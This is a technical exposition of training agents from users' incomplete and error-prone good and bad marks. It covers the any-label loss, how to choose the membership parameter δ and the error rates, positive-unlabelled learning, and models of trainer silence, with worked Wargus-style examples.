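Here δ only adds a constant to the loss. Membership probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same ratios as 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the designer's view of how common good actions are makes no difference, as long as δ is above zero. The first term is the loss used in *unlikelihood training* of language models.

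If there are only good marks and both δ and ε+ are zero, E = π(c+) and the loss is −log π(c+). The naive approach therefore assumes a user model in which every unmarked action is certainly unacceptable. Adding error-free bad marks in such a state changes nothing, because δ = 0 already implies that those actions are unacceptable. If δ is 1 and marks of both kinds are error-free, the loss becomes −log(1 − π(c−)), which does not depend on the good marks. When marks are error-free, good and bad marks both affect training only if δ is strictly between 0 and 1.

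Judah and colleagues used δ = 0.5 and no error in their experiments. Then E = ½(1 + π(c+) − π(c−)), and the loss over all M states is

L = −Σᵢ log(1 + π(cᵢ+) − π(cᵢ−)) + M log 2

Moving a percentage point of probability from an unmarked action to a good-marked one lowers this loss by the same amount as moving a point from a bad-marked action to an unmarked one. The formula in the 2010 paper lacks the minus sign in front of the sum. This looks like a slip, since Theorem 1 has the sign and, according to the paper, optimising the loss raises the probability of c+ and lowers that of c−. Minimising the formula as printed would do the opposite.

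### The push on each action

To find how training moves the scores, start with the effect of one score on E. As with complete sets, raising z(a) changes π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and every other π(b) at the rate −π(a)π(b). Weighting each change by the action's membership probability gives

∂E/∂z(a) = w(a)π(a)(1 − π(a)) − Σ_{b ≠ a} w(b)π(a)π(b)

= π(a)[w(a) − Σ_b w(b)π(b)]

= π(a)(w(a) − E)

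Dividing by E turns this into the slope of log E, so a gradient step of size 1 changes each score by

push on a = π(a)(w(a) − E)/E

An action's score rises if its membership probability is above the policy's current average and falls if it is below. When the sets are complete, w(a) is 1 inside O and 0 outside, and the formula reduces to the any-label gradient.

Without the division by E, this is the standard reinforcement learning gradient for a softmax policy, with w(a) as the reward. An appendix to *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses the same algebra to derive π(a)(Q(a) − V), where Q(a) is the expected long-run reward after action a and V is the average of Q(a) under the policy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves the version for tasks with many successive decisions, which has an extra factor for how often the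 policy visits the state. The pushes in a state always sum to zero. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives this property for updates from a single action.

The table shows the formula applied to the agent that attacks target 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The marks contain no errors, and the "after" columns show the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the scores.

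| Target | User's mark | Probability before | Push, δ = 0.5 | Probability after, δ = 0.5 | Push, δ = 0 | Probability after, δ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | bad | 70% | −0.70 | 48% | −0.70 | 45% |
| 2 | good | 10% | +0.40 | 20% | +0.90 | 32% |
| 3 | none | 10% | +0.15 | 16% | −0.10 | 12% |
| 4 | none | 10% | +0.15 | 16% | −0.10 | 12% |

For δ = 0.5, E is 0.2, so the push on target 3 is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2)/0.2 = 0.15. For δ = 0, E is 0.1, and the push on the same target is 0.1 × (0 − 0.1)/0.1 = −0.1. Target 1 loses the same amount either way, but δ determines which targets receive it. At δ = 0, the target marked good receives all of it, plus a little from the unmarked targets. The unmarked targets' probabilities still rise slightly, because target 1's score falls so much further than theirs. At δ = 0.5, the unmarked targets share in what target 1 loses. If the designer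 keeps δ = 0.5 but allows a 10% chance that each mark is mistaken, the pushes shrink to −0.43, +0.25, +0.09 and +0.09.

The unmarked targets gain only while E is below δ. Their pushes turn negative once the agent has mostly stopped attacking target 1 and E has risen past 0.5. E is an average of the membership probabilities, so it is highest when the policy attacks only the target with the highest membership probability, which is target 2 in both versions. With enough training, a policy that can set every score separately would therefore end up attacking only target 2 under either value of δ. But the pressure to separate equally good targets is weaker at δ = 0.5. For a policy that splits its attacks evenly between targets 2 and 3, the pushes on them are ±0.5 under the naive loss and about ±0.17 at δ = 0.5.

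### From scores to weights

When the scores come from shared features, as in Wargus, we find the change in a feature's weight by multiplying each action's push by the action's value on that feature and adding the results.

Take a single feature, the target's remaining health, with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 for targets 1 to 4. At δ = 0.5 the change in its weight is

−0.70 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = −0.40

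The agent becomes more inclined to attack weak units. The probabilities of targets 2 and 3 both rise from 10% to about 12%, while target 4 drops slightly below 10%, even though the loss pushed it up as strongly as target 3. The loss could not distinguish these two targets. Their probabilities moved differently because target 3's features resemble those of the action the user liked, while target 4's resemble those of the action the user disliked.

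### The price of a generous δ

A high δ protects unmarked actions, but it also weakens good marks on actions that the agent rarely takes. Suppose the user marks good an action that currently has probability 0.01 and marks nothing else. At δ = 0.5, E is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505, and the push on the action is

0.01 × (1 − 0.505)/0.505 ≈ 0.01

At δ = 0, E is 0.01 and the push is 0.01 × 0.99/0.01 = 0.99, about a hundred times as large. If there are nine other actions, all equally likely at the start, and training adjusts the scores directly in steps of size 1, the marked action reaches a probability of one half after five steps at δ = 0 and after a little over a hundred at δ = 0.5.

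This happens because of the division by E. At δ = 0, E is tiny for an action the agent rarely takes, so dividing by E cancels the small factor π(a) in front. At δ = 0.5, with no bad marks, E can't fall below 0.5, so dividing by it at most doubles the push. In the designer's model, the agent already acts acceptably about half the time, so there is little to correct.

Recent work on language models suggests how much that division can matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks such as mathematics problems, where a checker rates each answer right or wrong. If p is the model's probability of a right answer, ordinary reinforcement learning follows the slope of p and maximum likelihood follows the slope of log p, which is 1/p times as steep and so gives more weight to hard problems. The paper expands the logarithm as

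log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

and shows that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Its own method samples several answers, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the same average, which is the sampled counterpart of (w(a) − E)/E. It beat two standard methods, RLOO and GRPO, on every model and task the researchers tried. With E in place of p, the later terms of the expansion are small unless E is small. So a designer who sets δ = 0.5 and receives only good marks gives up most of the advantage of using a logarithm, and trains almost as if w(a) were an ordinary reward.

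A bad mark on the agent's usual choice restores the strong push. Suppose the agent attacks target 1 with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01, and the user marks target 1 bad and target 2 good. At δ = 0.5, E is now 0.02, and the push on target 2 is 0.01 × 0.98/0.02 = 0.49. The loss therefore works well when users reject the agent's choice and name one alternative, but the policy changes much more slowly when they suggest something better without marking the agent's choice bad.

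### Can the acceptable set be empty?

By definition, O(s) should contain at least one action, because some action must be best. But under the user model, the empty set has positive probability whenever no action is certain to be acceptable. For example, if δ = 0.1 and one of four targets has been marked bad, the probability that none of the other three is acceptable is 0.9³, or about 73%.

This looks serious, but it has no effect on training. To exclude the empty set, the designer divides the probability of every other set by 1 − Q(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The empty set contributed nothing to E, because the policy has no way of choosing an action from it. The new average is therefore E/(1 − Q(∅)), and the loss becomes

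−log E + log(1 − Q(∅))

The second term depends on the marks and on δ, ε+ and ε−, but not on the policy, so every gradient stays the same. However, ruling out the empty set changes the meaning of δ. In the example, each unmarked target then has a membership probability of 0.1/0.271, or about 37%. A designer who compares values of δ by their loss would also have to keep the second term.

A state in which the user marks every action bad can't be used for training. If ε− is zero, only the empty set of acceptable actions fits the marks, and the loss is infinite. With any positive ε−, all the membership probabilities are equal and the state contributes nothing to training.

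### Does it matter that actions are linked?

The product formula for Q assumes that actions belong to the acceptable set independently of one another, which is unrealistic. A user who would accept an attack on one nearly dead enemy would probably accept an attack on another. But the proof of Theorem 1 uses only the total probability of the sets that contain each action. *Level sets estimation and Vorob'ev expectation of random compact sets* (2010) calls this probability, as a function of the point, the *coverage function* of a random set. Two user models with the same coverage function therefore have the same loss.

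For example, targets 3 and 4 might each be acceptable with probability 0.5, but they could be acceptable independently, both or neither, or exactly one at a time. Consider the agent that attacks target 1 with probability 0.7. If both or neither are acceptable, the possible sets are {2, 3, 4} and {2}, with policy probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If exactly one is acceptable, the possible sets are {2, 3} and {2, 4}, with policy probability 0.2 each. The average policy probability is 0.2 in all three cases.

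Links between actions still matter when setting the membership probabilities. If the designer knows that each state has exactly one acceptable action, a reliable good mark on target 2 should reduce target 3's membership probability to zero. If similar targets tend to be acceptable together, the same mark should raise that probability. Judah and colleagues give every unmarked action the same δ, regardless of how the user has marked other actions.

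They also assume independence between states, and the loss does depend on this, because it lets them average in each state separately and add up the logarithms. Suppose two consecutive moments of a battle are nearly identical, and target 3 is acceptable either in both or in neither, with equal probability. An agent that attacks target 3 both times has a 50% chance of acting acceptably throughout, but the loss counts this as 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Now suppose target 4 is linked across the two moments in the same way, but independently of target 3. An agent that switches from target 3 to target 4 has a true chance of 25%. The loss rates the two policies as equal, although staying with one target is twice as likely to satisfy the user.

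### Taking the average before the logarithm

Taking the logarithm first, by computing −log π(O) for each possible set O and then averaging, fails if the empty set has any chance of being the true set. Every policy gives the empty set probability zero, so its loss is infinite. The average is then infinite for every policy, which leaves training nothing to minimise. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this, because the empty set only adds zero to the sum.

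If the empty set were excluded, the alternative would be usable but would train a noticeably different agent. After a single error-free bad mark on target 1, with δ = 0.5, there are seven equally likely sets, which are the non-empty combinations of targets 2, 3 and 4. These include {2} and {4}, so an agent that always attacks target 3 gets an infinite loss. The average of the logarithms is lowest for an agent that splits its attacks equally among the three targets. Under Theorem 1 the two agents have the same loss, and each has a 4/7 chance that its next attack is acceptable.

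So the alternative rewards hedging, which does not improve the next action but keeps every option available in case a later mark shows which ones are acceptable. It no longer requires the states to be independent, because the logarithm of a product is already a sum before averaging. But the designer has to specify which actions tend to be acceptable together, and in general has to sum over all possible sets of acceptable actions or sample from them.

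## Unmarked actions that may be just as good

Even with a generous δ, the best policy in a single state always takes the action marked good, as long as 1 − ε+ is greater than δ. What δ does set is the penalty for choosing an unmarked action instead. An agent that always takes the good-marked action has a loss of −log(1 − ε+) in that state, and one that always takes an unmarked action has a loss of −log δ. The difference is

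log((1 − ε+)/δ)

If good marks are never wrong, this is 0.69 at δ = 0.5, 1.39 at δ = 0.25 and 4.6 at δ = 0.01, and it grows without bound as δ approaches zero.

In a single state, the agent can avoid the penalty completely, so the penalty's size affects how fast it learns but not the final policy. When states share weights, the size can also affect the final policy, because a change that moves the agent closer to the marked action in one state can move it further away in another, and training has to balance the two penalties. At δ = 0, the loss is infinite for any policy that gives the marked actions zero probability in even one state, so a single odd mark can stop the agent from settling on one action in every state that looks similar.

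### Copying the user or picking the favourite

Suppose a policy has no feature that distinguishes four states, so it must take action A with the same probability p in all of them, and action B with probability 1 − p. The user marks A good in three of the states and B good in the fourth, and marks nothing else. If the marks are free of error, the total loss is

−3 log(δ + (1 − δ)p) − log(1 − (1 − δ)p)

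Setting the slope to zero gives

p = (3 − δ)/(4(1 − δ))

as long as this is no more than 1. At δ = 0 the best p is 0.75, which copies the frequencies of the user's marks. It rises to 0.81 at δ = 0.1 and 0.92 at δ = 0.25, and from δ = 1/3 upwards the agent always takes A. At δ = 0.5, for instance, always taking A has a loss of 0.69, against 0.87 for copying the user. More generally, if A has m good marks and B has a smaller number n, the agent drops B altogether once δ reaches n/m.

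How the two policies compare depends on why the user's marks differ. If A and B are both acceptable in all four states and the user happened to name different ones, both policies are always right. But if the states differ in a way not captured in the policy's input, and only A is right in three of them and only B in the fourth, then always taking A is right 75% of the time, while copying the user is right only 62.5% of the time. This is because an agent that copies the user sometimes takes B where A was needed and usually takes A where B was needed. In both cases, p = 1 is at least as good if the agent acts once in each state and the goal is to be right as often as possible.

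Copying is the better policy in some other situations. If a single unacceptable action ruins the whole task, always taking A is certain to fail, while copying succeeds in all four states about 11% of the time. If the agent has two independent attempts in each state and needs only one success, copying succeeds in 81% of cases and always taking A in 75%. Matching the frequencies may also be the designer's goal, for example in a game character that should play like a particular person.

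The example depends on the other action being unmarked. If the user marks B bad whenever they mark A good, and marks A bad in the fourth state, where they mark B good, δ drops out of the loss and the best p is 0.75. If the four states are one state that the user visited four times, the designer should merge the marks into a single triple. Both actions are then in c+, and the loss is zero for every p. Keeping the triples separate loses this evidence that A and B are equally acceptable, because the user model treats states as independent.

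### Counting the acceptable actions

A designer can work out δ from a rough idea of how many actions are usually acceptable. Suppose a state has ten actions, of which three are acceptable, and the user has correctly marked one good and one bad. Two acceptable actions remain among the other eight, so δ = 2/8 = 0.25. If a state has n actions of which k are acceptable, and the user has correctly marked g good and b bad, then

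δ = (k − g)/(n − g − b)

When marks can be wrong, the numerator uses the expected number of acceptable actions among the marked ones, (1 − ε+)g + ε−b, instead of g. With both error rates at 0.1, the example still gives 0.25, because the possible error in the good mark lowers the expected number by 0.1 and the possible error in the bad mark raises it by 0.1.

By this formula, δ should vary between states. After one bad mark it is 3/9, or 0.33, and after three good marks it is zero. After four good marks it is negative, which means the designer's k is too low for that state. Judah and colleagues instead use one value in every state. Their choice of 0.5 implies that a soldier with ten targets, one marked good and one marked bad, has five acceptable targets on average.

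That seems too many for Wargus, where half of the ten targets are on the soldier's own side. Attacking those five is almost never acceptable, so a designer could set their membership probability close to zero. If three of the five enemies are acceptable, and the user has marked one enemy good and one bad, each of the remaining three enemies gets 2/3. The average over all eight unmarked targets is still 0.25, but nearly all of the probability is now on the enemies. The proof of Theorem 1 allows this because it doesn't require unmarked actions to have the same value.

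The count should come from the states that users mark, which may not be typical. Users may stop the recording mostly at critical moments, when fewer actions than usual are acceptable. A figure for the whole game would then be too high for the training data. The designer could avoid this by asking the user about unmarked actions drawn at random from the marked states. If the user accepts 10 out of 40, the estimate of δ is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.07. Forty questions are a lot to ask of someone who has left 33 marks, but the designer may be able to reuse the estimate for similar users.

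### Why training cannot choose δ

If gradient descent adjusts δ, ε+ and ε− along with the policy's weights, it can lower the loss without changing the policy, by fitting a user model in which every action is acceptable. For example, when the agent attacks target 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, and the user has marked target 1 bad and target 2 good, E is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61 at δ = 0.5. Raising δ to 1 lowers the loss to 1.20. If ε− also rises to 1, so that every bad mark counts as a mistake, the loss is zero.

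Fitting usually works because a model's probabilities for the possible data must sum to one. If the model makes one outcome more likely, it must make others less likely, and its fit worsens when those others occur. The loss in Theorem 1 has no such penalty. It is computed with the marks held fixed and measures the chance that the agent's next action is acceptable, so any parameter value that makes acceptable actions more common lowers the loss. Testing on held-out marks doesn't help if the test uses the same loss, because δ = 1 gives the lowest loss there too.

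A designer could still train a policy for each of several values of δ and compare them by the same standard, such as how often each takes actions that the user marked bad in states held back from training. This may find a useful δ, but it doesn't estimate the share of unmarked actions that are acceptable, because the best δ for training also depends on the features and the amount of data. Estimating that share requires a model of how the user decides what to mark.

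### Reasons for silence

Using a single δ also ignores why an action has no mark. The user may never have considered the action, may have watched the agent take it without objecting, or may have skipped it after marking another action good.

If the user never considered an action, the designer can't infer anything about it from the lack of a mark. The probability that it is acceptable should then be the usual share of acceptable actions among options of that kind, which may be very low when most of the options are absurd.

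Silence about an action the user watched is different, and Loftin and colleagues model it in two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She then stays silent with probability μ+ if she thinks it was correct, and μ− if she thinks it was wrong. This gives two probabilities of silence:

- after a correct action, (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−
- after an incorrect action, εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

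(This ε is the chance of misjudging an action, whereas ε+ and ε− are the shares of marks that are wrong.)

If a fraction q of the watched actions are acceptable, Bayes' rule gives δ = qp₁ / (qp₁ + (1 − q)p₂) for the ones that get no response, where p₁ and p₂ are the first and second of these probabilities. The table uses ε = 0.085, the average that Loftin and colleagues estimated for their volunteers, and compares an agent that acts acceptably 25% of the time with one that does so 80% of the time.

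| Trainer's habit | μ+ | μ− | δ if q = 0.25 | δ if q = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Whether an unmarked action is likely to be acceptable depends about as much on the agent's competence as on the trainer's marking habits. Even when the trainer withholds reward from bad actions, a competent agent's unmarked actions have almost an even chance of being acceptable.

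Loftin and colleagues tested algorithms based on this model in a game where volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of twelve points around the screen. The basic algorithm assumed that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves, so it learned nothing from silence. Dogs using it learned the correct move for all twelve points in 53% of sessions. Two algorithms that averaged the feedback as numerical rewards did so in 17% and 19%. One ignored silence and the other counted it as a reward of zero, so the score of a correct move gradually fell after the trainer stopped praising it.

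A second algorithm infers the trainer's habit from moves whose correctness it has already worked out. In each state it chooses the action with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences)

where each count is for that action. The weight β is negative if silence has usually followed wrong moves and positive if it has usually followed right ones. For a trainer known to have μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, and an assumed ε of 0.2, one silence counts against an action about three-quarters as much as a punishment does. In the volunteers' sessions this algorithm was no faster than the basic one at reaching 50% or 75% accuracy, and only pulled ahead on the way to 100%. That makes sense, because it needs explicit feedback before it can interpret the silence.

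The model assumes that each state has one correct action, which was true of the rats. A reward for one move therefore counts as evidence against the other three. In the battle, a good mark on target 2 would count against target 3, which is the inference that any-label learning is meant to avoid. A designer would have to update each action's membership probability separately, as in the table.

Habits found in one group of trainers may not hold in another. The volunteers mostly used rewards in more than half of their sessions, but many of them came from dog-training forums, where this is the usual advice. When Loftin and colleagues gave the same task to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the workers responded to most right moves and most wrong ones in 86% of the sessions analysed, and mostly used rewards in only 11%. Showing the workers a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog made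 no significant difference. Individual trainers were fairly consistent. In about 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer kept the same habit in both halves.

Cederborg and colleagues use a simpler model. If Δ is the number of good marks on an action minus the number of bad ones, and each mark has probability C of being correct, the action is good with probability

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

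With their C of 0.7, one good mark gives 0.7, one bad mark gives 0.3, and no mark gives 0.5, the δ that Judah and colleagues chose. Counting silence as approval raises δ for watched actions to 0.7, the same as for one good mark. This setting may have worked best simply because q was high in recordings of better-than-random play, so an unmarked move should have had a high δ even if silence carried no information.

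The researchers also tried to control what the volunteers meant by silence. After the volunteers had marked the recordings with no instructions about silence, half were told that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. The volunteers then marked the same games again, mirrored so that they wouldn't recognise them. Agents trained on the first group's new marks did worse, averaging 447 and 371 points on the two boards, compared with 462 and 413 before. Agents trained on the second group's new marks did almost as well as before, averaging 459 and 410. But the first group had also been told to press the "good" button only when sure that a move was the best one. Their marks may have become worse because they stopped approving moves that were merely good enough.

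Neither group of researchers measured what users do about alternatives after naming one good action. A user who names the first acceptable action and then stops leaves the others unmarked, however good they are, so the count of 0.25 from the ten-action example applies. A user who checks all ten and marks every acceptable one leaves only unacceptable actions unmarked, so δ should be zero. The two users' marks can look identical if only one action was acceptable. A button for "no other action would do" would let users distinguish the two cases with one click.

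### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Many fields have data in which some positive cases are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of methods for such data, gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. The simplest method treats every unlabelled case as negative, which for marks means setting δ to zero. Most of the better methods assume that positives are *selected completely at random*, meaning that every positive has the same probability c of being labelled, whatever its features.

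Applied to marks, this means that the user marks a fraction c of all acceptable actions, and is no more likely to mark one kind than another. For an action with features x,

Pr(marked good | x) = c × Pr(acceptable | x)

A designer can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict which actions the user marks good, and divide its output by c. If it predicts a 10% chance of a good mark and c is 1/3, the action has a 30% chance of being acceptable. If the user didn't mark it, the chance falls to (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 22%. This gives each unmarked action its own δ, based on how closely it resembles the actions the user marked good. Dividing by c doesn't change the order of the actions, so a designer who only needs to rank them doesn't have to know c.

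Without c, the designer can't work out the share of acceptable actions from the data. If the user marks 10% of all actions good, it may be that 10% are acceptable and the user marks every one, or that 30% are acceptable and the user marks a third of them. Choosing between these requires a further assumption, for instance that some recognisable kind of action is always acceptable. Suppose attacks on a nearly dead enemy within reach are always acceptable, and the user marks 40% of them good. Then c is 0.4, the acceptable share of all actions is 0.1/0.4 = 25%, and the share among unmarked actions is 0.15/0.9, or about 17%. If such attacks are only sometimes acceptable, c must be higher than 0.4, so 25% is an upper limit. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) explains that these estimates depend on the labelled positives having the same distribution as the hidden ones.

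Users' marks are unlikely to meet that condition. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that labelled cases are often the more obviously positive ones. Suppose all of a game's obvious and subtle attacks are acceptable, but the user marks 60% of the obvious ones and only 5% of the subtle ones. A designer who estimates c from the obvious attacks will calculate that a subtle attack has a 5/60 chance of being acceptable, or about 8%, when the true figure is 100%.

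A different problem arises when the user stops after marking exactly one good action in each state. An acceptable action is then certain to be marked if it is the only one, but has a one-in-five chance on average if there are five. So c is lowest in the states with the most acceptable alternatives, where the designer most needs to avoid treating unmarked actions as bad. The standard methods also assume that every label is correct, and they do not use bad marks, which would provide known negatives.

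Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, drop the assumption of a constant c. They train a reward model, which predicts how satisfied a user would be with a chatbot's answer, from actions such as copying the answer. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. One network therefore estimates the probability Y that the user is satisfied, and another estimates the probability T that a satisfied user would copy the answer. If the user doesn't copy it, the probability of satisfaction becomes

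Y(1 − T)/(1 − YT)

For an answer with Y = 0.6, this probability is 0.13 if T is 0.9 and 0.57 if T is 0.1. The method uses these probabilities as training targets instead of a firm yes or no, and updates both networks in turn.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three data sets with known ratings. They hid most of the information by simulating users who copied only some of the good answers. The table gives R² for the predicted satisfaction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

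| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence counts as dissatisfaction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from not treating unmarked actions as bad, a mistake that several older methods also avoid. On UltraFeedback, the advantage over treating them as bad was about 0.65 when simulated users marked 10% of good answers, and about 0.10 when they marked 90%. Real users are probably closer to 10%.

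But the simulated users followed the same two-step process that the method assumes, so these scores are weaker evidence about real users than they seem. The chance of a copy is Y × T, so swapping the two networks would fit the observed copies equally well. Copies alone can't distinguish an answer that users like but rarely copy from one that they seldom like but copy whenever they do. Wang and colleagues' proof that their loss is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are already correct. They also report that ruling out satisfied but silent users lowers R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.68, but by their formulas this should turn the loss into the naive one, so R² should have fallen to 0.55.

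*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies the idea to a policy. A large language model answers each prompt once, and its answer is the only positive example. The small model then writes several answers, which count as unlabelled, and scores them using the large model's answer as a reference. Training moves the small model's probabilities towards these scores while keeping the model close to where it started. An unlabelled answer can therefore gain probability if it compares well with the positive one, and several good answers can keep some probability, whereas the any-label loss would let one of them take all of it. The method needs no human marks, but it depends heavily on the one reference answer. If that answer is wrong, the small model may give low scores to its own correct answers.

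## Wrong marks: random error and systematic bias

A user's marks can be wrong as well as incomplete. The user may click on the wrong soldier, misread the recording, or believe that a poor attack is a good one. Researchers use "noise" and "bias" loosely here, for three separate ideas.

Random mislabelling means that some marks differ from what the user thinks, in no particular pattern. Judah and colleagues represent it with ε+ and ε−, which they call noise parameters. They call δ a bias parameter, but it concerns unmarked actions and implies no fault in the user. When they describe δ = 0.5 as unbiased, they mean that an unmarked action is as likely to be acceptable as not.

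Systematic bias is a consistent slant in what the user approves. Suppose the user always favours the nearest enemy, even when a weaker one further away would be a better target. The user model has no parameter for this bias, because O(s) describes the user's opinion, right or wrong. This user's marks match O(s) every time, so ε+ and ε− are both zero.

### Converting flip rates

A designer who tests users on actions of known quality measures the *flip rate*, the chance that a user misjudges an action. To convert flip rates into ε+ and ε−, the shares of marks that are wrong, the designer also has to know how many of the judged actions are acceptable.

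Suppose the user judges 100 actions, of which 30 are acceptable, and wrongly marks 10% of the acceptable actions and 10% of the others. The user then marks 27 of the acceptable actions good and 3 bad, and marks 63 of the others bad and 7 good. Of the 34 good marks, 7 are wrong, so ε+ is 7/34, or about 0.21. Of the 66 bad marks, 3 are wrong, so ε− is 3/66, or about 0.05.

In general, let q be the share of judged actions that are acceptable, f₁ the chance that the user marks an acceptable action bad, and f₂ the chance that the user marks an unacceptable action good. Then

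ε+ = (1 − q)f₂ / [(1 − q)f₂ + q(1 − f₁)]

ε− = qf₁ / [qf₁ + (1 − q)(1 − f₂)]

For a user whose flip rates are both 10%, the results depend heavily on q:

| Share of judged actions that are acceptable | ε+ | ε− |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.31 |

If users mostly mark what the agent did, q rises as the agent improves. Good marks then become more reliable and bad marks much less reliable, even if the user is exactly as careful as before. A designer who measures ε− in the first session and keeps using that value will trust later bad marks too much.

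Marks have their intended effect only if ε− < δ < 1 − ε+, and the conversion also shows when this order holds. If unmarked actions are acceptable as often as judged ones, δ equals q, and the order holds whenever f₁ + f₂ < 1. It can fail when the two groups differ. For example, if q is 0.8 but only a quarter of the unmarked actions are acceptable, ε− is 0.31 and δ is 0.25, so δ falls below ε−.

### Limiting the damage from one mistaken bad mark

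When ε− is zero, an agent that always takes an action marked bad in a given state has an infinite loss, even if the mark was a mistake. With a positive ε−, the expected any-label loss in that state is at most −log ε−, as long as ε− is the lowest membership probability. For ε− = 0.05, the limit is 3.0.

The limit also changes how hard training pushes on an action's score. Suppose the user marks only one action, as bad, and δ is 0.5. If the agent takes that action 99% of the time, the push on its score is −0.99 when ε− is zero, but only −0.08 when ε− is 0.05. If the agent takes it 70% of the time, the pushes are −0.70 and −0.51. A positive ε− therefore mainly protects actions the agent already takes almost every time, perhaps because many other marks support them.

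This matters most when states share weights. Suppose a policy can't distinguish twenty states. The user marks action A good in nineteen of them and, by a slip, bad in the twentieth. With δ = 0.5 and no allowance for error, the loss is lowest when the agent takes A with probability 0.9, so one slip costs the right action a tenth of its probability in all twenty states. More generally, with G good marks and B bad ones on A, and both error rates equal to ε, the best probability is

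p = (G − B) / [(G + B)(1 − 2ε)]

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. At ε = 0.05, which is the actual share of wrong marks in the example, p is exactly 1. At ε = 0.02 it is 0.94.

But correct bad marks also have less effect. If the policy can't distinguish the states and the twentieth bad mark was right, the agent ignores a real exception. An agent that gives a terrible action 99% probability also gets the small push of −0.08, so one bad mark hardly corrects it. The user will probably mark the action bad again, but this helps only if the algorithm counts repeated marks.

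### Repeated and contradictory marks

If a designer merges several visits to a state into one triple, five bad marks on an action count the same as one, because c+ and c− are sets. If the user has marked the action both good and bad, the user model doesn't define its membership probability.

The formula that Cederborg and colleagues applied to their volunteers' marks fills this gap. It comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, who call their algorithm *Advise*. They assume that each mark has the same probability C of being right, independently of the others. If an action is acceptable, the probability of getting g good marks and b bad ones in a given order is C^g(1 − C)^b. If it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)^g C^b. When both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two, and cancelling the common factors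 leaves

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = g − b. With C = 0.8, two more good marks than bad ones give 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, and two more bad marks than good ones give 0.06.

A designer can replace the even starting odds with q:

qC^Δ / (qC^Δ + (1 − q)(1 − C)^Δ)

With q = 0.3 and C = 0.9, the membership probability is 0.79 after one good mark and 0.05 after one bad mark. These are 1 − ε+ and ε− from the example of 100 actions, so converting the flip rates means applying this rule to a single mark. The probability can be used directly as w(a) in the expected any-label loss, because Theorem 1 holds whatever membership probability each action has.

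Only the difference between the numbers of good and bad marks matters, so ten of each have the same effect as no marks. But when C is 0.8, an even split of twenty marks has only about a 0.2% chance of occurring, so seeing one is a reason to suspect that C is lower for this action or that the user's standard has changed.

### Does Advise allow several optimal actions?

The formula above allows any number of acceptable actions, since it considers each one separately. But the Advise algorithm doesn't act on it. Griffith and colleagues assume for simplicity that the teacher has exactly one optimal action in mind, and take the probability of action a to be proportional to

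C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

This is the same as a softmax policy in which every good mark adds log(C/(1 − C)) to an action's score and every bad mark subtracts it. At C = 0.8 that amount is 1.39. For the four targets, with one bad mark on target 1 and one good mark on target 2, the two formulas give:

| Target | User's mark | Probability if any number can be optimal | Probability if exactly one is optimal |
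| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | bad | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | good | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | none | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 4 | none | 0.50 | 0.16 |

If the user now marks target 3 good as well, the single-optimum formula lowers its value for target 2 from 0.64 to 0.43, while the other formula leaves its value at 0.80. The lower value is wrong as an estimate of what the user thinks of target 2, but it does little harm when used as a policy, because the agent now splits most of its attacks between two acceptable targets.

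The experiments with Advise could not reveal this problem. Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and the road-crossing game Frogger. Where a state had several optimal actions, they subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one, so that only one remained optimal. The agent also learned from the game's reward and chose actions by multiplying the probabilities derived from the teacher's marks and from the reward.

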